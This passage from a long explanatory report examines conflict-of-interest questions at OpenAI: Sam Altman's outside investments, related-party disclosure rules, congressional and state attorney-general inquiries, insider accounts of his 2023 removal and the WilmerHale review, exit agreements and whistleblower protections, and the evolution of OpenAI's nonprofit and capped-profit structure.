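Section 144 does not require a company to publish anything, but listed companies must also follow Item 404 of the SEC's disclosure rules. They must describe each deal worth more than $120,000 in which a director, an executive officer, a holder of more than 5% of the shares or a close relative of any of them has a material interest. They must name the person, give the value of the deal and of that person's interest in it, explain how they approve such deals, and identify any that bypassed the process. A company going public must cover its last three financial years. SpaceX's purchase of Cybertrucks became public through its prospectus, and Anthropic's prospectus had to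 meet the same standard.

Under Item 404, a company usually need not report a deal if its insiders' only interest is a board seat at the other firm, or if together they own less than 10% of that firm. OpenAI's dealings with Merge Labs might therefore not appear in a prospectus, because Altman has a board seat there but no equity. Its dealings with Cerebras might not appear either, because his $3.2 million stake was a tiny fraction of the company. His one-third stake in Helion is well above the 10% limit.

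### What OpenAI has in place

In March 2024, after a law firm reviewed Altman's removal, OpenAI announced that it was strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy. According to the Journal's April 2026 investigation, OpenAI's new board also created an audit committee to review conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman. The Los Angeles Times' *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* (2026) reported that the committee's "findings" were never disclosed, but it isn't clear that the committee reached any.

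| Step | What is known at OpenAI | What OpenAI has not published |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Altman told the board about Helion in 2022; some directors who removed him in 2023 felt they knew too little about his other holdings | A register of its leaders' outside interests |
| Review by people without a stake | An audit committee reviews conflicts | Which deals the committee examined and what it concluded |
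| Recusal | Altman testified that he stayed out of final decisions | The rule on when a leader must step back and who takes over |
| Fair terms | OpenAI declined to buy Helion shares | The price comparisons behind the deals it did sign |
| Written record | Some staff avoided an internal channel about Helion | The board's reasons for approving each deal |

OpenAI signed the Reddit deal two months after announcing the stronger policy, so the deal is the best available test of the new arrangements. Altman says he helped negotiate it at the board's request. If his account is right, the directors knew of the conflict and decided that his knowledge of the dispute was worth the risk. That may have been the right decision, but outsiders can't tell whether the policy allowed it or the board made an exception.

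Staff were reluctant to write about the Helion proposal, which is a bad sign for the procedure because the directors needed to read their doubts before deciding. A record is also less useful if the people with the strongest objections keep them out of it.

Charities must also report on their public annual tax returns whether they have a written conflict policy, whether their leaders must disclose their interests every year and how they enforce the policy. The answers show what procedures a charity claims to have, but not how well it followed them on a particular deal. Altman signed OpenAI's 2024 return under penalties of perjury (OpenAI, 2025).

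### The House Oversight Committee

On 8 May 2026, during the Musk trial, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman. He said the committee was investigating whether nonprofits' money had gone into startups to "artificially inflate valuations". He relied on press reports, mainly the Journal's article and Reuters' coverage of the trial. He did not ask Altman to testify, but he asked for a briefing from OpenAI's chief legal officer or another officer responsible for the audit committee. He also asked for every document and communication since 2015 about that committee and about OpenAI's conflict policies.

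Comer's requests fit the problem better than his stated concern does. He asked for OpenAI's policies and the audit committee's papers, which would fill most of the gaps in the table. His concern was that donated funds might be diverted to raise the value of companies in which executives have stakes. But OpenAI turned down the one investment he cited, and the money would presumably have come from its commercial arm, which is funded mostly by investors and customers rather than donors.

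OpenAI had until 22 May to respond. The letter was a request, not a subpoena, so the company was not legally required to comply. By early December 2026, no reply, finding or notice of closure was public. OpenAI may have briefed the committee privately, as Comer asked, or the committee may have stopped pursuing the matter. The committee in the new Congress, which takes office in January 2027, will have to decide whether to continue.

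### The states' request to the SEC

Four days after Comer's letter, ten Republican state attorneys general wrote to Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair. Montana led the group, which also included Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. The Journal's report, which Hindustan Times republished as *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO*, counted only six states.

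The attorneys general argued that Altman had "a history of self-dealing" and that, without equity in OpenAI, he had little personal reason to care how its shares performed. They worried most about public pensions. Many pension funds hold index funds, which must buy whatever is in the index they track. A company as large as OpenAI would soon join the main indexes, so the states' pension funds would be "forced buyers" of its shares, as Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) reported. Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, argued that Altman's leadership could put the state's investment accounts at risk, according to Montana Public Radio (MTPR, 2026).

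They wanted OpenAI's filings to disclose four things, which Columbia Gorge News listed:

- all of Altman's direct and indirect investments in companies that do business with OpenAI or may do so in future
- every transaction in which he sought OpenAI's money or custom for a company he had a stake in, and how the board handled it
- the circumstances of his removal in 2023, including what the board found about his candour and what OpenAI has done since
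- how OpenAI will manage and disclose his conflicts once it is listed

The states also want to know about deals that OpenAI rejected. Item 404 might not require OpenAI to disclose these, because it covers deals that a company has made or currently proposes. The states have good reason to ask, since the rejected Helion proposal reveals far more about Altman's conduct than many small contracts that went through.

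The attorneys general overstated the SEC's power when they wrote that it "must not permit that apparent misconduct to persist" after a listing. The SEC can delay an offering until the company's disclosures are complete, but it does not judge whether a company is well run. A chief executive may keep his outside investments if the prospectus describes them properly.

No SEC response to the letter was public by early December. SEC staff review draft filings in private and publish their correspondence with a company no sooner than 20 business days after its offering takes effect. If the staff have asked OpenAI about Altman's investments, investors may not see those questions until after the shares are on sale.

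### OpenAI's reported dealings with related parties

OpenAI submitted a confidential draft registration statement in June 2026. Fortune (2026) quoted an OpenAI executive as saying that in a public company "people are checking your balance sheet". The public can't do that yet because OpenAI hasn't released the draft. It must do so at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors.

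Some of OpenAI's financial figures have leaked anyway. The Information reviewed OpenAI's financial statements for the main report, *OpenAI's Light Balance Sheet Could Face a Hard Look Before IPO*, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*. About 72% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of running its models for customers, went to related parties such as Microsoft. 新智元 attributed further first-quarter figures to the draft prospectus, including $758 million of revenue from related parties and $488 million of computing that OpenAI paid for with its own shares.

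These numbers may not all come from the draft. The Information obtained other figures for the same quarter from documents that OpenAI had shared with shareholders, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI burned $3.7bn in the first quarter, The Information reports*. The accounts for 2025 leaked separately. Zitron (2026) based *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* on audited documents that the Financial Times independently verified. Quartz (2026) took its figures for payments between OpenAI and its backers from the leaked accounts, on which OpenAI declined to comment.

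| Period | Payment or revenue | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | OpenAI to Microsoft | $17.2 billion, about half of all spending | Quartz |
| 2025 | Microsoft to OpenAI | $303 million | Quartz |
| 2025 | SoftBank to OpenAI | $867 million | Quartz |
| January to March 2026 | OpenAI to related parties | 45% of all spending; 72% of cost of revenue | 新智元; The Next Web for the 72% |
| January to March 2026 | Related parties to OpenAI | $758 million, about 13% of revenue | 新智元 |

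Microsoft's own accounts support the general picture. Its annual filing recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI owed Microsoft another $6 billion at the end of that year, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). The revenue figure isn't directly comparable with the $17.2 billion for 2025, because it covers a different twelve months and OpenAI was growing fast. But it didn't come from a leak, and Microsoft would be liable for misstating it.

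OpenAI's $758 million in related-party revenue was 12 times the figure for the same quarter a year earlier, while its total revenue tripled. Related parties' share of revenue therefore rose from roughly 3% to 13%. These customers may simply want OpenAI's products, though their purchases are weaker evidence of demand than sales to unrelated customers, because an investor that buys from a company also supports the value of its own stake.

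Microsoft has conflicting interests as OpenAI's supplier and shareholder. If it charges OpenAI an extra dollar, it receives the whole dollar but loses only about 27 cents through its 27% stake, so it gains from higher prices even when they hurt OpenAI. The safeguard is that the Foundation, not Microsoft, appoints OpenAI's directors.

None of this shows that Altman profited. 新智元 presents the related-party figures and his personal investments as parts of one scheme, but most of the spending identified in the reports went to Microsoft, and OpenAI had bought no power from Helion by the time of the trial. The Microsoft spending and Altman's conflicts are separate issues, and a public filing would have to address both.

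### Charity regulators and the tax authority

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, complained to the IRS in 2025 about conflicts of interest at OpenAI. Anyone can file such a complaint about a charity. The IRS does not have to open a case, and taxpayer confidentiality law prevents it from telling the complainant or the public whether it has. No outcome was public by early December 2026. Outsiders would probably learn of one only if the IRS revoked OpenAI's tax exemption, the dispute reached court or OpenAI reported it.

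State regulators can be more open about conflicts of interest. When California and Delaware approved OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, they acknowledged concerns about such conflicts and about board independence, and attached conditions, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Nonprofit Quarterly reported that critics had complained that too much overlap between the nonprofit's board and the company's leadership would make it hard to tell whose interests the directors served. Under the final arrangement, seven of the nonprofit's eight directors also sat on the company's board.

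California may still be investigating OpenAI. The state's attorney general confirmed an "ongoing investigation into OpenAI" in reply to a public records request, according to Aguilar and Bracy (2026) in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition that campaigns against the company's conduct, so they have an interest in making the matter sound serious. They don't say what the investigation covers. Agencies often cite an open investigation as a reason to withhold records, so the reply may mean little more than that California is monitoring the conditions it set.

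### Partisan and commercial motives

OpenAI has reason to be suspicious of its accusers. Comer had supported Musk's work on the Department of Government Efficiency, which included targeting nonprofits accused of fraud, and he sent his letter while Musk was suing OpenAI. Musk's SpaceX also owns a competing AI developer. OpenAI has called Musk's lawsuit commercially motivated and part of "an ongoing pattern of harassment", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*. The Markup (2025) reported that another rival, Meta, urged California's attorney general in December 2024 to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Raw Story's *GOP zeroes in on Sam Altman for self-dealing* objected that Republicans were investigating Altman while ignoring the Trump family's investments.

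Partisanship doesn't fully explain the scrutiny, though. Altman and Musk are both allies of President Trump, so Republicans had no simple party reason to prefer one over the other. Pressure also came from groups with no obvious stake in a rival. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had asked California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. EyesOnOpenAI, which has more than 50 member organisations, later asked the SEC to insist on full disclosure before any listing. About a week before the attorneys general wrote about OpenAI, SOC Investment Group had similarly asked the SEC to examine SpaceX's filings.

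The accusers' motives don't affect whether Altman owns a third of Helion, because he confirmed his stake under oath, but they matter a good deal for a phrase like "a history of self-dealing". The attorneys general's letter and Comer's both rest largely on the same Journal investigation, and the attorneys general published no evidence of their own. OpenAI could answer many of the accusations by publishing its conflict policy and a list of the deals that its audit committee has reviewed.

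## What have insiders reported, and how reliable are their accounts?

OpenAI keeps its audit committee's decisions private, so outsiders know how its leaders dealt with one another mainly from what some of those leaders have said. They have talked most about November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and OpenAI rehired him within days. Directors and executives have since described those events on podcasts, in depositions and in open court, but they disagree about what the events meant.

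Five questions help to judge any insider's account:

- Did the witness see or hear the thing, or did a colleague pass it on?
- Does a document from the time support it, ideally one written before there was a dispute to win?
- Did the witness speak under oath, with opposing lawyers free to ask questions?
- Do other witnesses agree, and did they learn of it separately?
- What does the witness stand to gain or lose? Insiders may own shares, run a rival company, have a part in a lawsuit or need to defend a decision of their own.

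A personal stake can make an insider's account more believable, as when a shareholder says something that could lower the value of her own shares.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at the company. The three outside directors were Helen Toner, a policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora.

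Sutskever said in a deposition on 1 October 2025 that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. He waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". When the outside directors asked him for evidence, he wrote them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

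According to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026), Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document on 16 November that dismissed Altman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. The next day they announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities" (Fortune, 2023), but they gave no examples. Brockman, whom they had also removed from the board, quit in protest.

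Over that weekend the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed the idea and recalled that Toner supported it most. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. By Sunday night the board had chosen Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati, who was by then working to bring Altman back. More than 750 employees threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft. Murati was the first to sign it, and Sutskever signed it too. On 21 November OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

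The employees' letter is the largest show of support that insiders have given any AI executive. But most signers had never attended a board meeting, and many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which Altman's dismissal put in doubt. The letter is good evidence that staff wanted the company to survive under Altman, but it provides hardly any evidence about whether he had misled the directors.

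### What the directors and executives said later

Toner gave the first detailed explanation in a May 2024 podcast interview. She said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and had left them to find out about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Two years later she repeated the last point under oath in Musk's lawsuit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

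Toner voted to remove Altman and has that decision to defend. She also had reason to resent him, because he had discussed with Sutskever whether to remove her from the board after she published an article in October 2023 that praised Anthropic. Sutskever called the article "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. At Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer raised another connection to Anthropic. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. None of this makes Toner's account false, but it does mean that her account needs corroboration.

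In recorded testimony, Murati said Altman told "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Asked whether he had been candid with her, she answered, "Not always." A written complaint she gave Altman in September 2022 supports part of this. In it, she wrote that constant panic caused "chaos and churn" and that he raised problems with other people instead of with her. She wrote the complaint more than a year before the crisis, when she had no lawsuit or rival company to consider.

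Murati nevertheless wanted Altman to stay, and she testified that the board's handling of his dismissal "caused complete and utter chaos", according to Financial Express' *My concern with Sam was…*. She described her own concerns as "completely management related". Toner said that evidence from Murati and Sutskever had materially added to the board's worries about deceit and about Altman's resistance to oversight. The directors therefore drew a graver conclusion from Murati's evidence than she did. Toner was scathing about Murati's refusal to back the decision in public, saying she had waited to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

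Murati now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, so she might gain if customers or staff lost faith in Altman. But she supported him in 2023, which makes it harder to attribute her criticism to an old grudge.

Sutskever's position is even more unusual, because testimony that helped Musk could have cost him a great deal of money. He told the court in May 2026 that his OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He also runs a rival developer, Safe Superintelligence, but few people would damage a $7 billion holding to help a startup. He repeated that Altman had pitted executives against each other, and said such conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AI.

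The weakness of Sutskever's memo is its sourcing. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. So did the claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out as its head for similar behaviour, which she was repeating from a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it, and Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham has publicly denied that the firm dismissed Altman. The memo named several people the board might want to speak to, but Sutskever knew of no director who had spoken to any of them. He told OpenAI's lawyer that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

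Sutskever saw some of what he reported himself. Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. But Murati gave Sutskever much of the rest of his information, and the two of them informed the board. Three people described the same pattern, but on many of the details they amount to one source.

Jurors also heard from McCauley, Fortune (2026) reported. While Altman was on the stand, Musk's lawyers attacked his credibility by confronting him with the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury rejected Musk's case (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). It was deciding whether OpenAI had wronged Musk, so it could reach that verdict without deciding whether Altman had been honest with his board in 2023.

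### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, formed a committee to review what had happened and chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the review, according to OpenAI (2023). Both men had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back. WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. It looked at the issues the old board had known about and at others it found during the review.

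OpenAI announced the results in March 2024 but published only a summary, which the committee released. OpenAI reported that WilmerHale had found:

- a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, which led to his dismissal
- no concern about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors behind the board's decision
- a rushed process, with no full inquiry and no chance for Altman to respond
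- a board that acted within its discretion, although Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal"

According to OODA Loop (2024), Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith and described what happened as "simply a breakdown in trust". Altman rejoined the board the same day.

People on both sides have claimed more from the summary than it supports. WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement "accurately recounted" its reasons. This means the directors did dismiss Altman because they thought he wasn't candid, but it doesn't settle whether they were right. WilmerHale also found that his conduct did not mandate removal, but a board may keep an executive who has misled it, so this finding doesn't establish that he told the truth.

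The finding about product safety and Toner's account can both be true, although she listed misinformation about safety processes among her reasons. Directors who believe an executive has misled them about a safety check may dismiss him because they can't trust him, without thinking any product is dangerous. The full report might show whether WilmerHale saw it that way and how it assessed each of Toner's examples.

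WilmerHale had better access than any journalist. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but the two were reviewing the dismissal of a chief executive whose return had put them on the board, and a finding against him could have restarted the crisis. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, agreed with the firm on one point, calling the process "rushed" and blaming the board's inexperience.

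### Exit agreements that tied shares to silence

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of future profits. Staff earned the right to keep these units, or "vested" them, by staying for a set time. Vested equity ordinarily belongs to the employee, like wages already paid.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, refused. He told The New York Times that he had been ready to give up about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. According to Fortune (2024), Jacob Hilton, another former researcher, wrote that he had signed only to avoid losing his equity.

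Altman apologised within days. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, that the clause should never have been in any document, and "I did not know this was happening and I should have." Vox then published company papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' units. Chief executives sign many documents without reading every clause, so the signature weakens his denial but doesn't prove that he knew. The press has not reported any testimony in which he was questioned about this under oath.

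OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where it had made the same promise in return. It also removed the terms from its standard exit papers. In July 2024 a group of whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators and to waive any reward for doing so. SEC rules forbid companies from obstructing such reports. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make them.

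Anthropic's restrictions on departing employees were milder. In July 2024 co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had barred people from criticizing it and from disclosing that restriction. He said that Anthropic had never tied such terms to vested equity, was removing them from its agreements and would not enforce those already signed.

These agreements affect how much weight to give what former employees said, or didn't say, before May 2024. Some former OpenAI employees stood to lose a million dollars or more by speaking out, so their silence did not necessarily mean they were content with the company.

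### The right to warn

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers they worried about broke no law. They asked companies for four commitments:

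- to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and never to punish critics through their equity
- to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

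OpenAI had already announced an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors when it published the WilmerHale summary. It later published its policy on raising concerns. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, graded seven developers and found that none of the others had published theirs. A hotline that sends reports to the company's own managers meets only part of what the signatories asked for, because it gives employees no one else to report to if their concern is about those managers.

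California has since given some of these requests legal force. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, forbids developers from punishing certain employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a danger. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report.

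The Act has two large gaps. It covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who happens to find a problem may have to rely on older laws about reporting crimes. It also doesn't protect anyone who goes to the press or posts on social media. The European Union extended its whistleblower directive to breaches of its AI Act from August 2026. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect AI workers nationwide and void agreements that waive their rights.

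### The New Yorker investigation and "The OpenAI Files"

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spent a year and a half on a New Yorker article about Altman, published in April 2026. They interviewed more than 100 people and obtained over 200 pages of documents, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*. They also spoke to Altman several times. The article is 16,000 words long, according to the Lawfare podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026).

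Farrow and Marantz's main claim is that people close to Altman had doubted for years whether he could be trusted with the technology. They based it partly on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quoted the reporters' description of the memos as recording "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Farrow and Marantz found no single decisive piece of evidence. Altman answered them in a blog post, according to AI Directory.

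Amodei's memos were the most important new evidence. Sutskever had described his own memo in his deposition six months earlier, so its main charge was already public. Amodei had left OpenAI by early 2021, well before Murati gave Sutskever her screenshots, which makes him a separate witness to an earlier period. But he is also the chief executive of OpenAI's closest rival, and he had fought for power inside OpenAI. According to Sutskever's memo, Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever, who had turned against Altman by then, thought Altman should have refused those demands. Amodei's notes are valuable as a record of what was said and when, but less so as a judgment of who was right.

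Two campaign groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files* online in June 2025. It compiles press reports, court papers, company documents and former employees' statements under four headings: OpenAI's restructuring, Altman's integrity, safety and openness, and conflicts of interest. The groups argued that OpenAI had weakened its founding commitments and that its leaders needed much closer oversight. They said that neither Musk nor any OpenAI competitor had funded or helped the project.

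*The OpenAI Files* is useful for finding the original documents, but it contains little new evidence. Toner's complaint is still one complaint when it is repeated in a news story, the collection and a politician's letter. OpenAI later used the Musk lawsuit to demand records from the Midas Project, including records of its funding. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Musk was behind some of its critics.

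### Insiders at Anthropic and elsewhere

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly" and that both were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). He had worked at the two companies for three years, mostly at OpenAI and for only four months at Anthropic, but the story's headline credited him with three years at "the lab".

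Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He pointed out that he no longer gained from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", which partly answers the suspicion that warnings about all-powerful AI are a kind of advertising. He still holds OpenAI equity, but he told 100 million people that OpenAI is reckless, so he was probably not trying to raise its share price.

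He witnessed less than his posts suggest. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would "have to cut corners" in the future. He did witness the mood at Anthropic first-hand, and he said that colleagues there used phrases like "endgame" and "crunch time". His claims about when AI might escape control are forecasts, and his access to the company doesn't make them reliable.

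Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as their makers intend) at Anthropic, confirmed part of the story while defending his employer. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He said that current models posed no such threat and that Anthropic was "trying its best", but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. An employee had little to gain from admitting this while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so the admission deserves more weight than his assurance that the company is trying.

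California's new law probably would not have protected Coxon if he had stayed, because pretraining research isn't obviously risk management and he took his concerns to the public.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He had direct knowledge of the work, but he joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left in February 2026. He wrote in a letter that it was hard to let values govern actions there, but he described no incident that anyone could check.

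Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, quit Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers, and said that the company had acted very responsibly. Other researchers have since left Google over safety. Mills noted that they left after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Meta's staff had "fudged a little bit" the test results of its Llama 4 models by using different versions for different tests. He had not run the team that built Llama 4, and he was launching his own company. But his claim is easier to check than most, because Meta's announcement of the models in April 2025 mentioned that an experimental chat version had earned one of the headline scores.

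### Two claims put to the test

Two claims about OpenAI's products come from some of the same people but differ greatly in reliability. One is that OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling its outside directors. The other is that it released GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, without a safety review.

| Test | ChatGPT launched without the outside directors' knowledge | GPT-4 Turbo released without a safety review |
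|---|---|---|
| First-hand knowledge | Toner and Shivon Zilis were directors at the time | Murati heard what Altman told her; Sutskever had it from her |
| Documents | Directors' recollections | Screenshots from Murati about a lawyer's opinion |
| Oath | Toner and Zilis both testified | Murati testified about Altman's words; Musk's lawyer made the wider claim |
| Independent agreement | Two directors with different loyalties; Altman's allies played it down without denying it | Sutskever relied on Murati |
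| Witnesses' stake | Toner is defending her vote; Zilis is close to Musk | Murati runs a rival; Musk was suing |

The ChatGPT claim holds up well. Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", Khaleej Times reported. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so her testimony alone would be weak evidence against OpenAI, but Toner has no such ties to Musk. Taylor and Summers replied to Toner in The Economist in May 2024 that ChatGPT had been a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They did not say that the directors had known about the release, though they had every reason to say so if it were true.

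Their reply affects what the claim proves. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were directors, so only the outside members were unaware of the launch. If nobody at OpenAI expected a hit, Altman may have thought the launch too minor to mention. He would then have misjudged what his board needed to know, which is a lesser fault than concealment.

The claim about GPT-4 Turbo is much weaker. According to Futurism's *Under Threat of Perjury*, Murati said under oath that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviewed models before release, and that she didn't believe him. Sutskever's memo seems to discuss the same episode. This is fairly good evidence that Altman misdescribed the lawyers' advice, but not that the model was released without review, because Murati could have sent it for review anyway once she learned that the lawyers disagreed.

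Musk's lawyer asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that none was needed. Schizer answered that no board could accept such conduct, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported, but he was responding to a hypothetical and had no knowledge of the facts. Asked whether the model had gone through the review board, Sutskever said he didn't know, though in 2023 he had thought he did. The review board's records should show whether it had. Microsoft shared that board with OpenAI, so either company could release them.

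## How did OpenAI's mission and control change between 2015 and 2026?

The four directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023 ran a charity. By design, the investors with billions of dollars in its commercial arm had no vote on the decision. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still chooses the company's directors. But since 2023 OpenAI has abolished the limit on investors' profits, given shareholders a way to remove directors and narrowed the range of decisions in which the mission must come first.

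### A charity and its Charter

OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in December 2015 as a nonprofit. It had no shareholders, so its directors chose their own successors and could dismiss the people who ran it. Its funders were donors and could expect nothing back. In the certificate of incorporation, which fixes a corporation's legal purpose, the founders wrote that OpenAI would fund AI research, would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" and would not exist for anyone's private gain. In their launch announcement, they added that they wanted to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

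In April 2018 OpenAI published its Charter, a statement of principles that gave the mission its present form but did not change anyone's powers. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", benefits all of humanity. OpenAI's leaders feared that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for precautions, so they promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared OpenAI's values and came close to building AGI first. They also expected to need a lot of money, and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and others with a stake in OpenAI.

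A company with that mission could succeed without building AGI itself. In some circumstances the mission might even require the company to stand aside, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argued.

### The capped-profit company of 2019

Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted, so in March 2019 it created a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership and could dismiss its chief executive, while investors could not elect or remove anyone. OpenAI told investors that its duty to the mission outranked any duty to make a profit, and that they would be wise to think of their money as something like a donation.

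The 2019 announcement also included a rule on conflicts of interest. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership, and only directors without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The rule covered only stakes in OpenAI itself, so a director's stake in one of OpenAI's suppliers fell outside it.

OpenAI limited what investors could earn. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times the money they invested, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If that investor's share of OpenAI's profits came to $3 billion, the remaining $2 billion would go to the nonprofit.

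Very few investments return a hundredfold, so the cap would have little effect unless OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in history. Its leaders thought AGI might make it that valuable, and they presented the cap as a way to share the proceeds with everyone. They expected to set lower caps for later investors. OpenAI has never published the full list of caps, so outsiders can't calculate how much investors could have received before the nonprofit's share began.

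Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell AGI at all.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that investors putting in large sums wanted conventional shares and a simpler structure.

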